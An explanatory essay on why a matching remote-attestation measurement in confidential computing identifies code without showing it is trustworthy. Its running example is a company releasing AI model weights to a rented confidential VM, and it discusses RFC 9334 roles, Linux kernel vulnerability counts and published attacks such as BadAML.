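# Why a matching measurement does not show that the measured code is trustworthy

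## What a measurement is and what a match establishes

In remote attestation, a computer gives a distant party signed evidence of which code it has loaded. A protected component of the computer passes the code through a cryptographic hash function, which turns an input of any length into a short value, called a digest, that changes completely if even one byte of the input changes. The component signs the digest, and the distant party compares it with the digest of the code it expected. A match identifies the code, but does not show that the code is free of flaws or hidden traps, or that it does what the distant party wants. One common name for the expected digest, "known-good value", makes it easy to assume otherwise.

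The technique is central to confidential computing, which aims to run software on a rented server without trusting the server's operator. On an ordinary cloud machine, the hypervisor, the host program that runs customers' virtual machines, can read and change everything in their memory. A trusted execution environment (TEE) is an area whose memory the hardware shields from the host's software. A confidential VM is a whole virtual machine, including its guest operating system, inside such an area. AMD sells the technology as SEV-SNP and Intel as TDX.

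Suppose a company has trained a large AI model and wants to run it on a rented machine with a GPU. The model's weights are a very large file of numbers, and anyone who copies the file has the model. So the company, which we'll call the model owner, stores the weights encrypted on the provider's disks and keeps the decryption key on its own server. It will release the key only to a confidential VM that runs the software it expects: a Linux kernel, a GPU driver, and an inference server, the program that loads the weights and answers requests. Then a machine the owner has never seen sends evidence of what it has loaded and requests the key, which the owner can't take back after releasing it.

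*Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, by Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, includes a closely related case in its list of uses for attestation. In that case, a manufacturer's service releases a machine-learning model, or the key to one, after a device has passed attestation. The Internet Engineering Task Force published the document in 2023 as RFC 9334, and it supplies most of the field's common terms.

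### Measuring the machine at launch

On an AMD server, a small separate processor on the CPU chip, called the secure processor, does the measuring. It runs its own firmware, and the hypervisor cannot read its internal state. *AMD SEV-SNP*, a technical primer by Asad, McClurg and Woodhead (2026), describes the process. The hypervisor hands over the new VM's initial memory one page (4 kilobytes) at a time. For each page, the secure processor hashes the contents and builds a record containing the running digest, the page's hash, the address where the page will sit, its type and its access permissions. The hash of that record becomes the new running digest.

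```
new digest = SHA-384(old digest, SHA-384(page), address, type, permissions)
```

Each step uses the result of the previous one, so the final digest depends on the whole sequence. Changing one byte in one page, or loading the same pages in a different order or at different addresses, produces a different digest. After the last page, the secure processor finalizes the digest, which is the launch measurement.

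In a typical launch, these pages hold the virtual machine's firmware, the Linux kernel, the initial ramdisk (a small file system the kernel uses to get started), the kernel's command line and the starting state of the processor. For some pages, the digest includes the address but not the contents. One of these pages holds secret keys that differ from launch to launch, so including its contents would make every measurement different and unpredictable.

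The launch measurement does not cover anything the VM loads after booting. Asad and colleagues list file systems on disk, code from the network and changes in the state of the running system among the things it leaves out. This matters to the model owner because the GPU driver and the inference server may well be on a disk. Two VMs could boot the same firmware and kernel, report the same launch measurement and then run different inference servers, one of which sends the weights to an unauthorized party. One remedy is to include a single hash of the entire disk image in the launch measurement, for instance by putting it on the kernel's command line, and to have the kernel check each disk block against that hash when reading it.

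### Measuring what loads later

Another remedy is to go on measuring after launch. The guest hashes each further component before starting it and feeds the hash into an append-only register. Software cannot write a value of its choice into such a register. It can only extend it:

```
new value = H(old value, measurement)
```

H is the hash function, applied to the two inputs joined end to end. Intel's TDX has hardware-backed registers of this kind. On SEV-SNP, a confidential VM can use a virtual Trusted Platform Module (TPM), which is a software version of a common security chip and runs in a more privileged layer of the VM than the guest operating system.

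Suppose the register starts at zero and the guest loads the GPU driver, then the inference server, then the server's configuration file.

```
r0 = 0
r1 = H(r0, hash of driver)
r2 = H(r1, hash of inference server)
r3 = H(r2, hash of configuration)
```

An owner who knows the three expected hashes can calculate r3 in advance and compare it with the register's final value. If somebody has swapped the driver, r1, r2 and r3 all change. Nobody knows how to choose later inputs that would return the register to the expected value, so later code can't remove the swap from the record. If the three components are right but a fourth program loads after them, the register changes again and no longer matches r3.

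All of this depends on measuring each component before it runs, because a malicious driver that ran first could submit the legitimate driver's hash in place of its own. Birkholz and colleagues describe a cascade in which code in read-only memory measures the bootloader, the bootloader measures the kernel, and the kernel can measure applications, each before handing over control. Nothing measures the lowest layer, so the checking party has to rely on someone's assurance about it, usually the manufacturer's.

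A single final value is hard to check on a working system, where many files load and their order can vary. Linux's Integrity Measurement Architecture (IMA) therefore also logs the path and hash of each file the VM accesses, as far as IMA's policy covers them, and extends a register with each entry. In *Attestable Audit*, Imamura (2026) explains that a checker recomputes the register value from the log, which exposes any altered or missing entry, and then checks the entries against its own policy. That policy might allow a given program only with certain hashes, or refuse library versions with known severe vulnerabilities.

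The IMA log is weaker evidence than the launch measurement. The secure processor makes the launch measurement where the guest cannot alter it, whereas the guest's own kernel writes the log. An attacker who takes over that kernel cannot delete what is already in the register, but controls what is added to it afterwards.

Inference servers often come as containers, which are programs packaged with the files they need. Imamura describes a further arrangement for containers, in which the host supplies the hash of a policy at launch. The policy lists the permitted container images, and its hash becomes part of the signed report. A program inside the VM checks the policy against the hash before it starts any container. The checker then has to compare the launch measurement, the hash of the policy, and the image digests inside the policy with the expected values.

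### The signed report

The VM can now request a report from the secure processor. On SEV-SNP the report is about a kilobyte and contains the launch measurement, the versions of the chip's firmware and microcode, settings such as whether the host may debug the VM, and 64 bytes that the VM supplies. The secure processor signs the report with a key that it derives from the firmware versions and from secrets fused into that one chip at the factory. AMD certifies the key through a short chain that ends in AMD's root key. Anyone with an authentic copy of the root certificate can therefore check that a genuine AMD chip running that firmware signed the report.

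The 64 free bytes let the owner check that nobody is replaying an old report. The owner sends a fresh random number, and the VM includes it in those bytes. The VM can also include the hash of the public key it will use for an encrypted connection. Asad and colleagues stress that a valid signature is not enough. The checker must also compare the launch measurement with the expected value, refuse a VM with debugging switched on, require a minimum firmware version, and check the 64 bytes.

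A GPU built for confidential computing has its own firmware and its own signed evidence, and the processor's report does not cover it. RFC 9334 calls a machine that combines the two a composite device. Each part produces evidence about itself, and a lead part collects the evidence and sends it on. Both sets of evidence must pass before the owner releases the key.

### Who compares what with what

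RFC 9334 divides the work among roles, which fit the example as follows.

| Role | What it does | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Attester | Produces the evidence | The confidential VM with its GPU |
| Endorser | Vouches that the attester can measure and sign properly | AMD or Intel, and the GPU's maker |
| Reference value provider | Supplies the expected measurements (reference values) | The makers of the kernel, the driver and the inference server |
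| Verifier | Checks evidence against reference values, endorsements and a policy | A service that the owner runs or hires |
| Verifier owner | Writes the verifier's policy | The owner's security staff |
| Relying party | Acts on the verifier's result | The owner's key server |

One organization can fill several of these roles. An owner that writes its own inference server is the reference value provider for that component, and it may well run the verifier and the key server on one machine. Reference values need not come from a software maker either. When the components are public, the owner can compute the expected launch measurement itself with a tool that takes the firmware, the kernel, the ramdisk, the command line and the number of virtual processors. To start from source code, the owner needs a build that comes out identical to the last byte, and a single embedded timestamp is enough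 to spoil that. (With closed software the owner usually has to take the maker's value as given.)

Under the RFC, a verifier can, for instance, test whether a value in the evidence equals a reference value, lies in a range between reference values, or belongs to a set of them. A verifier may also check one item of evidence against another. In the example, the launch measurement must equal one particular value, the chip's firmware version must be at or above a minimum, and the driver's hash must be on a list of, say, four acceptable builds.

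Ranges make sense for version numbers but not for hashes. Changing one line of a driver produces a build whose hash bears no resemblance to the old one, whether the new line is a correction or malicious. From the hashes alone, a verifier can tell that something changed, but not how much, or whether for better or worse.

A match is agreement between a reported measurement and a reference value. The RFC describes its effect this way: "Reference Values with matching Evidence produce acceptable Claims." A Claim is one asserted item of information, such as "the kernel has this hash". "Acceptable" means that the Claim agrees with a value somebody supplied and satisfies a policy somebody wrote. The RFC's sentence does not mention the quality of the code. Elsewhere, Birkholz and colleagues write of systems in a good state "for some value of 'good'", and they distinguish trust, which is a choice one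 party makes about another system, from trustworthiness, which is a quality that system has or lacks. Asad and colleagues write that "the measurement itself is identity, not behavior", so a match can help show that code is known, but not that it is good.

### The provisos

A match lets the model owner conclude only that the machine loaded and measured the same bytes that somebody used to compute the reference values. Even that holds only if the hash function resists collisions, the hardware and its signing keys are sound, and the report comes from the machine the owner is talking to.

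The hash function is the smallest concern. A collision is a pair of different inputs with the same digest, and a dishonest software maker could use one to show reviewers a harmless version and ship a harmful one. But for a 384-bit hash such as SHA-384, finding a collision by generic search takes around 2^192 hash computations, far more than any computer can perform, and nobody has published a practical shortcut.

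The hardware has a worse record. *DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026) showed that an attacker with brief physical access to an Intel TDX server can get a valid report that gives a backdoored VM the measurement of a legitimate one. XCA's *Mior* (2026), from a team at ETH Zurich, reaches a similar result on AMD's SEV-SNP without physical access. According to The Hacker News' *New Mior and Skyfall Attacks Let Rogue Cloud Hosts Steal Secrets* (2026), that attack needs control of the server's hypervisor and BIOS, and the team ran it on a single recent chip. The need for that control offers little reassurance, because SEV-SNP is meant to protect against a host that has it. AMD has issued a firmware fix dated August 12, with further updates for server makers due in December.

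Attestation has also failed to reliably link the report to the machine the client is connected to. Attested TLS combines attestation with TLS, the protocol that secures most web connections. Sardar, Moustafa and Aura (2026), in *Identity Crisis in Confidential Computing*, found that an attacker could divert a client of an attested TLS protocol to a different server. Sardar, Dubeyko and colleagues (2026), in *Intra-handshake (aka Early) Attestation Considered Harmful*, examined seven ways of tying the evidence to the connection during connection setup, under a threat model in which the VM's short-lived connection key can leak. They proved all seven insecure, so a client can accept evidence from one machine while it talks to another. They recommend attesting after the connection is in place, and some vendors have already switched.

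Any of these failures would be reason enough to withhold the key, but chip makers and protocol designers can repair them. It is harder to say what risk remains when none of them has occurred. We therefore assume from here on that the hash, hardware, signing keys and connection are all sound, and that the model owner has a true match. This means the confidential VM requesting the key has loaded, byte for byte, the kernel, driver and inference server from which the reference values were computed.

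## Known code, approved code and good code

The model owner has a true match but still has to decide about the key. People call the matching software known, approved or known-good, often as if the terms meant the same thing.

Code is *known* when somebody has identified its exact bytes. It is *approved* when somebody has also put its measurement on a list of acceptable measurements. It is *good* when it has the security properties the relying party needs, whether or not anyone has checked. For the model owner, the most important property is that the software never lets the decrypted weights leave the confidential VM.

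Known code is not necessarily approved, and approved code is not necessarily good. An antivirus company has a hash for every malware sample in its collection, so it knows those files exactly, but it approves none of them. An owner who adds a GPU driver to the approved list because it is the vendor's latest release has approved the driver without fixing any of its bugs. The reverse implications also fail. A corrected driver released this morning may be good even though it is not on anyone's list yet.

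When software is closed, its maker knows the code, but its owner may know only the digest. Imamura points out that a verifier who gets only a reference value from the maker can confirm only that something with that digest is running. Imamura credits Sadeghi and Stüble with observing in 2004 that a digest identifies code but does not guarantee how it behaves. Sadeghi and Stüble, like Haldar and colleagues, proposed attesting to properties instead.

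*Attestation Results for Secure Interactions* (2026), a draft Internet Engineering Task Force standard by Voit, Birkholz and colleagues, makes a similar distinction in the codes that a verifier sends back. The value 2 means that a machine has loaded only "a recognized genuine set of approved executables", scripts and other files. The value 32 also means that the set is recognized and genuine, but adds a warning that the verifier cannot vouch for part of it because of known bugs or vulnerabilities. For configurations, "known and approved" and "no known vulnerabilities" have separate codes. No code means "free of vulnerabilities", and it is hard to see how a verifier could honestly send such a code. The draft also doesn't require a verifier to prove how it arrived at a value, so an owner who receives a 2 learns only that the software is on someone's list of approved code.

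### Trusted and trustworthy

Security engineers drew a related distinction, between trusted and trustworthy components, long before confidential computing. Ross Anderson's *What Is Security Engineering?* (2020) uses the definitions of the US National Security Agency (NSA), in which a trusted component is one whose failure can break the security policy and a trustworthy component is one that won't fail. In Anderson's example, an NSA employee who sells key material to a Chinese diplomat is trusted, because he is in a position to do the damage, but he is not trustworthy. Anderson doesn't use "trusted" to mean "approved", which he keeps as a separate term.

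The GPU driver is trusted in this sense because it runs inside the guest's kernel, where a fault in it can expose the weights. Even a very badly written driver would be trusted in this sense if it ran there.

*Why Trust is Bad for Security* (Gollmann, 2006) traces this use of "trusted" to the 1970s. In the Bell-LaPadula model, a formal model of access control, "trusted subjects" were exempt from the mandatory rules. The US Department of Defense's 1985 criteria for evaluating computer systems, known as the Orange Book, defined the trusted computing base (TCB) as all the hardware, firmware and software mechanisms that together enforce a security policy. Engineers now use the term for everything whose failure could break the system's security. Gollmann notes that a TCB requires trust but does not guarantee it.

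Gollmann blames the trusted computing industry for blurring the distinction. The Trusted Computing Group, which specifies the TPM, defined a "root of trust" in its 2004 glossary as a component that must always behave as expected, because nobody could detect its misbehavior. That is a trusted component in the old sense. The glossary then refers to the "trustworthiness of the platform", which Gollmann reads as a leap from trusted parts to a trustworthy whole. His reading is a little harsh, since the glossary refers only to describing characteristics that affect trustworthiness. But people do make that leap. For example, *Towards Quantum-Resistant Trusted Computing* (2026) describes a quote, the TPM term for signed evidence, as proof that the device's current state "is trustworthy and has not been tampered with". A quote can help show what the state is, but whether that state deserves trust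 depends on the software.

These sources also disagree about what makes a component trustworthy. Shirey (2007), in *Internet Security Glossary, Version 2*, reserves the word for a system whose behavior somebody can convincingly validate, for instance through formal analysis or code review. Gollmann reports that engineers in the 1980s likewise required evidence. Under Anderson's definition, code that nobody has reviewed might be trustworthy. "Good code" here follows Anderson, whose definition is convenient because it leaves evidence, which can be wrong, as a separate question.

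Birkholz and colleagues instead distinguish trust, which is a choice, from trustworthiness, which is a quality. The two sentences that make this distinction first appeared in Birkholz's *Remote Attestation Procedures Architecture* (2020), a draft of the RFC, and the published version kept them word for word. But the draft has no reference value provider role, and suggests that reference values might come with the policy or with an endorsement. The RFC gives their supplier a separate role, which makes it easier to ask whose claims an approval depends on.

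Both senses of "trust" apply when the owner releases the key. The owner chooses to release it, and from then on every component that could leak the weights is trusted in Anderson's sense, including components the owner has never heard of.

### From a match to a safe secret

To get from "the measurement matches" to "my weights are safe", the owner needs all of the following to be true.

1. The evidence is genuine: a real TEE produced it, recently, about the machine that is asking for the key.
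2. The hash identifies the bytes, so that no other code would give the same measurement.
3. Those bytes come from the source code that somebody examined.
4. The examination covered the property the owner needs.
5. The examination reached the right verdict.
6. The property survives the configuration and the inputs that the code meets at run time.

Comparing the two digests tests only whether the VM loaded the bytes behind the reference value. (The signature, the certificates and the random number serve to test the first premise.)

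If the bytes are the same, the two digests match regardless of how the code was reviewed. They match whether the reviewer was careful or careless, whether the reviewer read the code that went into the build or last month's code, and whether somebody looked for leaks of the weights or only for crashes. An observation that would be the same whether a premise is true or false is no evidence for that premise, so a match is no evidence that the review was adequate.

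Auditing source code and compiling it into a reference value takes time and more expertise than most end users have, according to *They don't care about this* (2026), a study of whether outsiders can rebuild TEE software byte for byte. An owner who takes the value from the maker relies on the maker's build process. Rebuilding the software helps only to the extent that the compiler is trustworthy, and Imamura notes that a malicious toolchain defeats his scheme even if somebody has measured the toolchain. A reviewer can avoid the problem by examining the finished executable, but fewer kinds of audit work on executables.

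What an examination covers depends on its method. A thorough, correct search for memory errors may still miss a feature that uploads files, because that feature contains no memory error. Imamura contrasts formal proof with fuzzing, which runs a program on many generated inputs. A proof checker may establish a theorem relative to a stated specification and assumptions. A clean fuzzing result means that no failure was found during that campaign. Both results can be correct without covering the property the owner needs.

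Run-time conditions can then undo a property that the examiner correctly found. Suppose the inference server has a debugging feature, off by default, that returns the contents of its memory on request. A reviewer might reasonably approve the server. But if the setting is in a file that isn't measured, a host who can edit that file can turn the feature on without changing any measurement. Anderson warns of systems that "broke badly" when a particular application ran on them, although vendors had advertised them, or evaluators had even certified them, as secure because the hardware was.

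*A Confidential Computing Transparency Framework for a Comprehensive Trust Chain* (2024) similarly concludes that attestation cannot detect vulnerabilities or backdoors in the components it covers. The paper makes an exception for users who build and install the whole software stack themselves on correct, reviewable hardware. That exception seems too broad, because building software yourself secures the step from source to binary but does not remove flaws in the source.

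The conclusion depends on every premise, so doubt about any of them adds to the doubt about the conclusion. An owner could estimate the probability of each premise, assuming the earlier ones are true, and multiply the estimates to get the probability that all the premises are true.

### Four hard cases

The definitions are easy to accept in the abstract. The following cases put more strain on them.

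| Case | Known? | Approved? | Good? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A malicious program with an honestly published hash | Yes | If somebody lists it | No |
| A flawed binary, the day before and the day after disclosure | Yes, on both days | May change overnight | No, on both days |
| A second build that behaves exactly like an approved one | Once somebody has identified it | Only if its own hash is on the list | If the first build is |
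| A bug-free program that logs prompts by design | Yes | Possibly | Depends on who is relying on it |

A correct hash identifies a program's bytes but does not show what its publisher intended. Suppose a company publishes an inference server and its correct hash, and the server copies the weights to the company's own machines. If the hardware works, every VM that loads the server produces a true match. The company might even publish the source code, including the lines that copy the weights, and count on nobody reading them.

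Suppose a driver is on the owner's list on Monday, and on Tuesday a researcher discloses a flaw in it that lets an attacker read the weights. The driver's bytes and measurement are the same on both days, and the flaw was already there on Monday. Running the driver is riskier on Tuesday because more people, including attackers, know about the flaw. The draft by Voit and colleagues requires a verifier to give a warning precedence over an affirmation wherever both apply. Once the verifier learns of the flaw, it should therefore send a 32 (warning) instead of a 2 (affirming), even though the measurement hasn't changed. Tuesday's warning doesn't protect a key that the owner released on Monday.

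Suppose one engineer compiles the inference server at noon, another compiles the same source at one o'clock, and the compiler embeds the build time in each file. If the program never uses that timestamp, the two files do the same thing on every input, but their hashes are completely different. If only the noon build is on the list, the owner's key server refuses the other build even though it is just as good. So a failed match doesn't show that code is bad, just as a successful match doesn't show that it is good. The mistake here causes an outage but leaks nothing. Refusing is still the right policy, because the owner can't use the hash alone to tell a harmless rebuild from a hostile one.

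Suppose an inference server has no bugs and protects the model's weights perfectly. As its manual explains, it also stores every prompt and passes it to the operator for analysis. This may be good code for the model owner, who cares about the weights, but not for a patient who types in a medical question and expects nobody to keep it. Both can verify the same evidence, get the same match and be right to make opposite decisions about whether to trust the server. In *Requirements and Technology for Computer Security*, Butler Lampson writes that "a trusted system must be trusted for something". Similarly, code must be good for something. A review showing that the server meets its specification helps the patient only if the specification forbids keeping prompts.

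### A program taken over after launch

In all four cases the loaded program keeps running as its makers wrote it, but an attacker can change that. Suppose that an hour after the owner releases the key, somebody sends the inference server a malformed request that exploits a memory error. The sender can then run their own instructions inside the server's process and copy the decrypted weights from its memory.

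The launch measurement does not change, because the secure processor finished it before the guest started. If the owner now asks for a new report with a new random number, the compromised VM passes the request on, and the secure processor signs a genuine report whose measurement correctly matches the expected one.

The random number helps to date only the signature. Birkholz and colleagues note that the values in a report may be much older than its signature. They add that a machine's state can change immediately after it produces its evidence, so a checking party can shorten the time between the evidence and the check but can't eliminate it.

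Registers that the guest extends while it runs help with some attacks. According to *They don't care about this*, Intel's TDX has five measurement registers, four of which can change at run time, whereas SEV-SNP reports a single measurement. But such registers typically record files as they load, so an attack that stays in a running process's memory loads no file and leaves no entry. If the attacker then starts a new program from disk, the kernel may still record that.

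*Attestation* (Coker, Guttman and colleagues, 2008) explains that simple hashing can't verify a running program, because the program's state changes as it executes and there is no single correct digest to compare it with. The paper calls for measurement tools that understand the structure of what they inspect, that run where the target can't interfere with them, and that a remote party can trigger on demand. According to the paper, if a machine reports an unmodified kernel and the checking party has reason to believe the report, that party can rule out only the misbehavior that a kernel corrupted *at the time of measurement* would have made possible.

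Coker and colleagues also suggest frequent re-attestation, since one might be able to vouch for a machine for the next 15 minutes but not for a day. This helps a bank, which can refuse the next transaction, more than it helps the model owner, because an attacker with a fast connection may need less than 15 minutes to copy the weights.

In this example, the server's code was bad even before the takeover, because the memory error was there at launch and whoever examined the server missed it. In a variant, the attacker logs in with an administrator's stolen password and every component works as written. In that case, the examination may have been flawless, and the failure lies in how people configured and ran the system.

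### What Rice's theorem does and does not imply

Comparing hashes can't show that code is good, and no tool can correctly determine this for every program. This follows from a theorem that Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953. It covers any property that depends only on what a program computes, and that some programs have and others lack. No procedure can take an arbitrary program and always determine correctly, in a finite time, whether it has such a property.

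The argument is short enough to give for the owner's case. Suppose somebody had a perfect leak checker, which always determines whether a program ever sends out the key. Take any program P and any input x, and write this new program:

```
run P on x, with no access to the key or the network
then send out the key
```

The new program leaks the key exactly when P stops on x. So the leak checker would determine, for every program and input, whether the program stops. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can do that, so no perfect leak checker exists.

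Rice's theorem is about a procedure for *all* programs, and people sometimes conclude too much from it. The model owner needs to judge only one kernel, one driver and one inference server. It is easy to prove that a program which adds two numbers and stops will never send out a key. Researchers have proved much more than that. In 2009 a team in Australia completed a machine-checked proof that the C code of seL4, a small operating-system kernel, does what its specification requires. Rice's theorem doesn't rule out such proofs, though they are only as useful as their specifications and assumptions.

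The theorem also allows a checker that is never wrong but sometimes gives no answer. A cautious owner could accept only programs that come with a proof the checker can confirm, but would then reject some good programs that lack one.

The theorem also assumes a machine with unlimited memory. A confidential VM with one gigabyte of memory has about 8.6 billion bits, and so at most 2^8,600,000,000 memory states. A checker could in principle work through them all, but there are far too many to do so in practice. The owner's main obstacles to a proof are the size and complexity of real software and the work of specifying what it should do.

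The theorem doesn't apply to comparing hashes, because a hash depends on a program's text, not its behavior. Two builds can behave identically and have different digests. A computer can check a digest almost instantly because the check ignores behavior, but for the same reason the check can't settle whether the code is good.

### What a match rules out

A match is still useful because it rules out unnoticed substitution. Without that protection, even the best review would be of little use to somebody renting a machine. A model owner could spend a year examining an inference server and then unknowingly send the key to a different program. Asad and colleagues list what an attacker could do without attestation: skip the encryption and lie about it, tamper with the code before it loads, or replace it with another program. The customer could not tell any of these from an honest deployment.

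Reviews and attestation depend on each other. The *Confidential Computing Transparency Framework* paper makes attestability a precondition for useful transparency, because without it users can't confirm that a running instance matches the reviewed version. Its example is AWS Nitro, the architecture under Amazon's cloud machines. Amazon published the findings of an outside audit, but according to the paper, the audit gives no technical guarantee that the designs the auditors examined match those in production.

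A match lets the owner identify the file a rented machine has loaded without relying on the provider's word. The owner still needs to know whether that file is good, but somebody can investigate that once for every machine that loads it. If customers take their reference values from a public list, a maker also can't secretly give one of them a special build, because that build's hash won't be on the list.

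Coker and colleagues describe an attack that became public in March 2008, in which criminals inserted code on the servers in each of the 300 stores of Hannaford Brothers, an American grocery chain. The code kept the card details from every purchase and periodically sent them out. It compromised more than 4.2 million cards and seems to have gone undetected for months. Regularly comparing the servers' software with an expected list could have exposed the extra code, as long as the measurements covered the relevant files and were taken after the break-in.

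Checking the measurement protects only against substitutes that are not on the model owner's list. If the list contains four driver builds, a hostile host can load whichever is easiest to attack, and the measurement will match.

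## Large trusted computing bases: the Linux kernel and GPU drivers

A confidential VM with a GPU contains many programs that could leak the weights. In *Why Should I Trust Your Code?*, Delignat-Lavaud, Fournet and colleagues discuss a model provider in the same position as the model owner. They expect corrupt hardware that signs false reports to be rarer than a genuine TEE compromised, for example, through buggy or malicious code inside it, because the software inside TEEs is so diverse and complex.

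### The measured stack

An owner who acts on a match accepts roughly the following components.

| Component | What it does | Source code | Evidence that should cover it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virtual firmware | Starts the VM and hands the kernel a description of the hardware | Often open | Launch measurement |
| Boot loader, initial ramdisk, command line | Load and configure the kernel | Usually open | Launch measurement or a later register |
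| Linux kernel | Controls memory, files, network and devices | Open | Launch measurement or a later register |
| NVIDIA's kernel-mode drivers | Set up the GPU and hold the keys for talking to it | Open | Disk hash or a later register |
| CUDA runtime and user-mode driver | Turn a program's requests into work for the GPU | Closed | Disk hash or a later register |
| GPU firmware | Boots and manages the GPU | Closed | The GPU's own report |
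| Libraries | Do the mathematics and decode text, images and video | Mostly open | Disk hash or a later register |
| Inference server | Loads the weights and answers requests | Often open | Disk hash or a later register |

The kernel is by far the largest open component. Its source tree has grown to over 40 million lines, according to Tom's Hardware's *Linux kernel nears record 2,000 vulnerabilities per release*. seL4, the small kernel with a machine-checked proof, had about 8,700 lines of C at the time of the proof, and verifying it took a specialist team years. Linux is thousands of times larger, though the comparison is a little unfair because seL4 leaves device drivers, file systems and networking to separate programs, which an owner would still have to trust or contain.

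Some TEEs are much smaller than a virtual machine. Intel's SGX, for example, protects an enclave, which is part of a single program. Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues explain that enclaves encourage a minimal TCB, but developers often have to put considerable effort into restructuring their programs. A full VM runs existing software unchanged, but its TCB is large and keeps changing.

The model owner doesn't really have this choice. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2025) points out that NVIDIA's confidential computing for GPUs works only with a confidential VM of the TDX or SEV kind. An owner who wants the GPU therefore needs a VM running an operating system that NVIDIA's driver supports. That usually means Linux, but it may not be the version of Linux that most people review. For one multi-GPU mode, NVIDIA's release notes list Ubuntu 24.04 and, on Intel TDX, a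 vendor's fork of the 6.12 kernel. A review of the main kernel applies to a fork only where the two have the same code.

### Counting kernel vulnerabilities

The number of known flaws in Linux is rising fast. Developers release a new version of the kernel every nine or ten weeks, and for much of the 6.x series each release fixed about 500 flaws with a CVE, the public identifier for a disclosed vulnerability. In August 2026 Greg Kroah-Hartman, who maintains the stable releases, published a chart of the counts since version 6.9. From this chart, Tom's Hardware and TechSpot's *AI is finding thousands of bugs in Linux* (2026) put version 7.2 above 1,500, while Linux Magazine's *2,000 Vulnerabilities per Linux Release* puts it at nearly 2,000. Either way, the count has at least tripled since 6.19, three releases earlier.

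AI tools found most of the new flaws. Linux Magazine stresses that more discoveries don't necessarily mean the kernel contains more vulnerabilities. Some of these flaws may have been there for years, including in kernels on owners' approved lists.

The kernel's two thousand CVEs do not each give an attacker a way to steal the weights. The kernel's developers began issuing their own CVEs about two years before LWN's *Kroah-Hartman*, an item on a Linux news site, reported that Linux had become the world's largest issuer in 2025. The policy on the Linux kernel documentation's *CVEs* page is to be deliberately "overly cautious". Almost any kernel bug might be exploitable, and this is often unclear when the bug is fixed, so the team assigns a CVE to any fix it identifies as potentially relevant to security. A member of the team, replying on LWN, denied that it hands out CVEs freely and wrote that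 it keeps them to flaws that pose a possible risk. These accounts are compatible because a possible risk is a low threshold, so an owner learns little from a CVE about whether anyone can exploit the flaw.

Much of the affected code also never runs on a given machine. Drivers make up about 70% of Linux, according to a figure cited in *Asterinas* (Peng, Tian and colleagues, 2025). TechSpot describes the vast majority of the CVEs as low-priority or confined to obsolete drivers and features. Maintainers have deleted old drivers and the whole subsystem for ISDN telephone lines after they had accumulated dozens of CVEs.

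In *Re: 432 Linux kernel CVEs* (2026), a message signed Greg KH, Kroah-Hartman suggested filtering the list automatically by comparing the files that each CVE affects with the files that went into the kernel an administrator runs. He wrote that about 10% of the CVEs remain on a "normal" system. For version 7.2, that would leave between 150 and 200. This is still a lot to read for each release, and the filter shows only that the VM's kernel contains the affected file, not that an attacker can reach the flaw.

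The count also generally leaves out flaws that nobody has fixed, because the team automatically assigns a CVE only once a fix is in a stable kernel. Under the policy, users should also assume that some fixes without a CVE matter. Some flaws are outside forgotten drivers. In *Zack's Kernel News*, Brown relays a complaint by Artem S. Tashkinov about a run of serious flaws in 2026, including Copy Fail, Dirty Frag and Fragnesia. Tashkinov wrote that failures in "core subsystems" forced several new point releases within days.

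Bugs in drivers for absent hardware matter more in a confidential VM than on an ordinary computer, where such drivers are mostly harmless. The host chooses which virtual devices to present to the VM, so a hostile host can present one that nobody has sold for twenty years. If the VM's image includes the matching driver and nothing blocks it, Linux may load it. The owner therefore needs to know which drivers the host could cause the VM to run, which may be many more than the VM needs.

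### Who can reach a flaw

Linux developers have traditionally worried most about hostile programs running on the machine, and less about outsiders who can reach it over a network or through a port. In *Confidential Computing in Linux for x86 virtualization*, Reshetova and Bilbao add the host to the list of attackers, and this changes which kernel flaws are dangerous.

The host sits between the guest and almost all of its hardware. When the guest's kernel queries the size of a virtual disk or reads a network packet from shared memory, the host supplies the input. Reshetova and Bilbao distinguish malformed input from malicious input. Malformed input might give a length greater than the guest's buffer, so careless code writes past its end. Malicious input can be well formed, such as a false time that makes an expired certificate look valid, or values that make the guest's random numbers predictable.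 A search for memory errors would catch only the malformed kind. The kernel's page on Intel Trust Domain Extensions (TDX) recommends treating memory shared with the hypervisor like memory shared with ordinary programs, because both are "completely untrusted".

Remote clients can send packets to the kernel's network code and requests to the inference server. The TEE doesn't protect against them, because the service has to accept their input. The host can send the same input, since it carries the VM's network traffic and can open its own connections. Requiring clients to log in reduces exposure only for code that runs after the login check.

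Many kernel flaws are useful only to someone who can already run a program inside the VM. If the inference server is the only program that outsiders can influence, these flaws add little risk to the weights, because an attacker would first have to take over the server, which already holds the decrypted weights in memory. They matter more if the VM also runs other companies' containers, or if its designers put a risky task, such as decoding uploaded images, in a separate process with no access to the weights. In those cases, the kernel keeps an attacker who controls a container or the separate process from reaching the weights.

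The same CVE can therefore be urgent for one owner and irrelevant for another. For example, Reshetova and Bilbao mention CVE-2020-24490, a flaw in Linux's Bluetooth code that an attacker within radio range could exploit. An owner whose kernel was built without Bluetooth can ignore it. A flaw in the virtual network card's driver needs attention even if it got a low severity score, because the people who assign scores often assume that the host is honest.

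### BadAML

*BadAML* (Takekoshi, Mori and colleagues, 2025) shows how much a host can do to a guest that has passed attestation. The attack uses ACPI, a standard from the 1990s for describing a machine's hardware to its operating system. Part of the description is small programs in a bytecode called AML, which the kernel interprets. These programs can read and write memory because configuring hardware sometimes requires it.

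The manufacturer writes the AML for a physical computer, but in a VM the hypervisor supplies it at boot. This was harmless as long as everyone trusted the hypervisor. A confidential VM is designed not to trust the hypervisor, yet its kernel still runs the AML the hypervisor supplies, with the kernel's own access to the encrypted memory.

Takekoshi and colleagues used AML to place arbitrary code in the guest kernel's memory, on both Linux and Windows, without affecting the attestation. The secure processor had correctly measured the expected firmware and kernel. The kernel then interpreted the AML, as its developers had intended. The attack did not require breaking the encryption, forging a report or finding a memory error. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026), a paper on another attack against AMD's processors, attributes the result to boot-time attestation not covering the ACPI tables.

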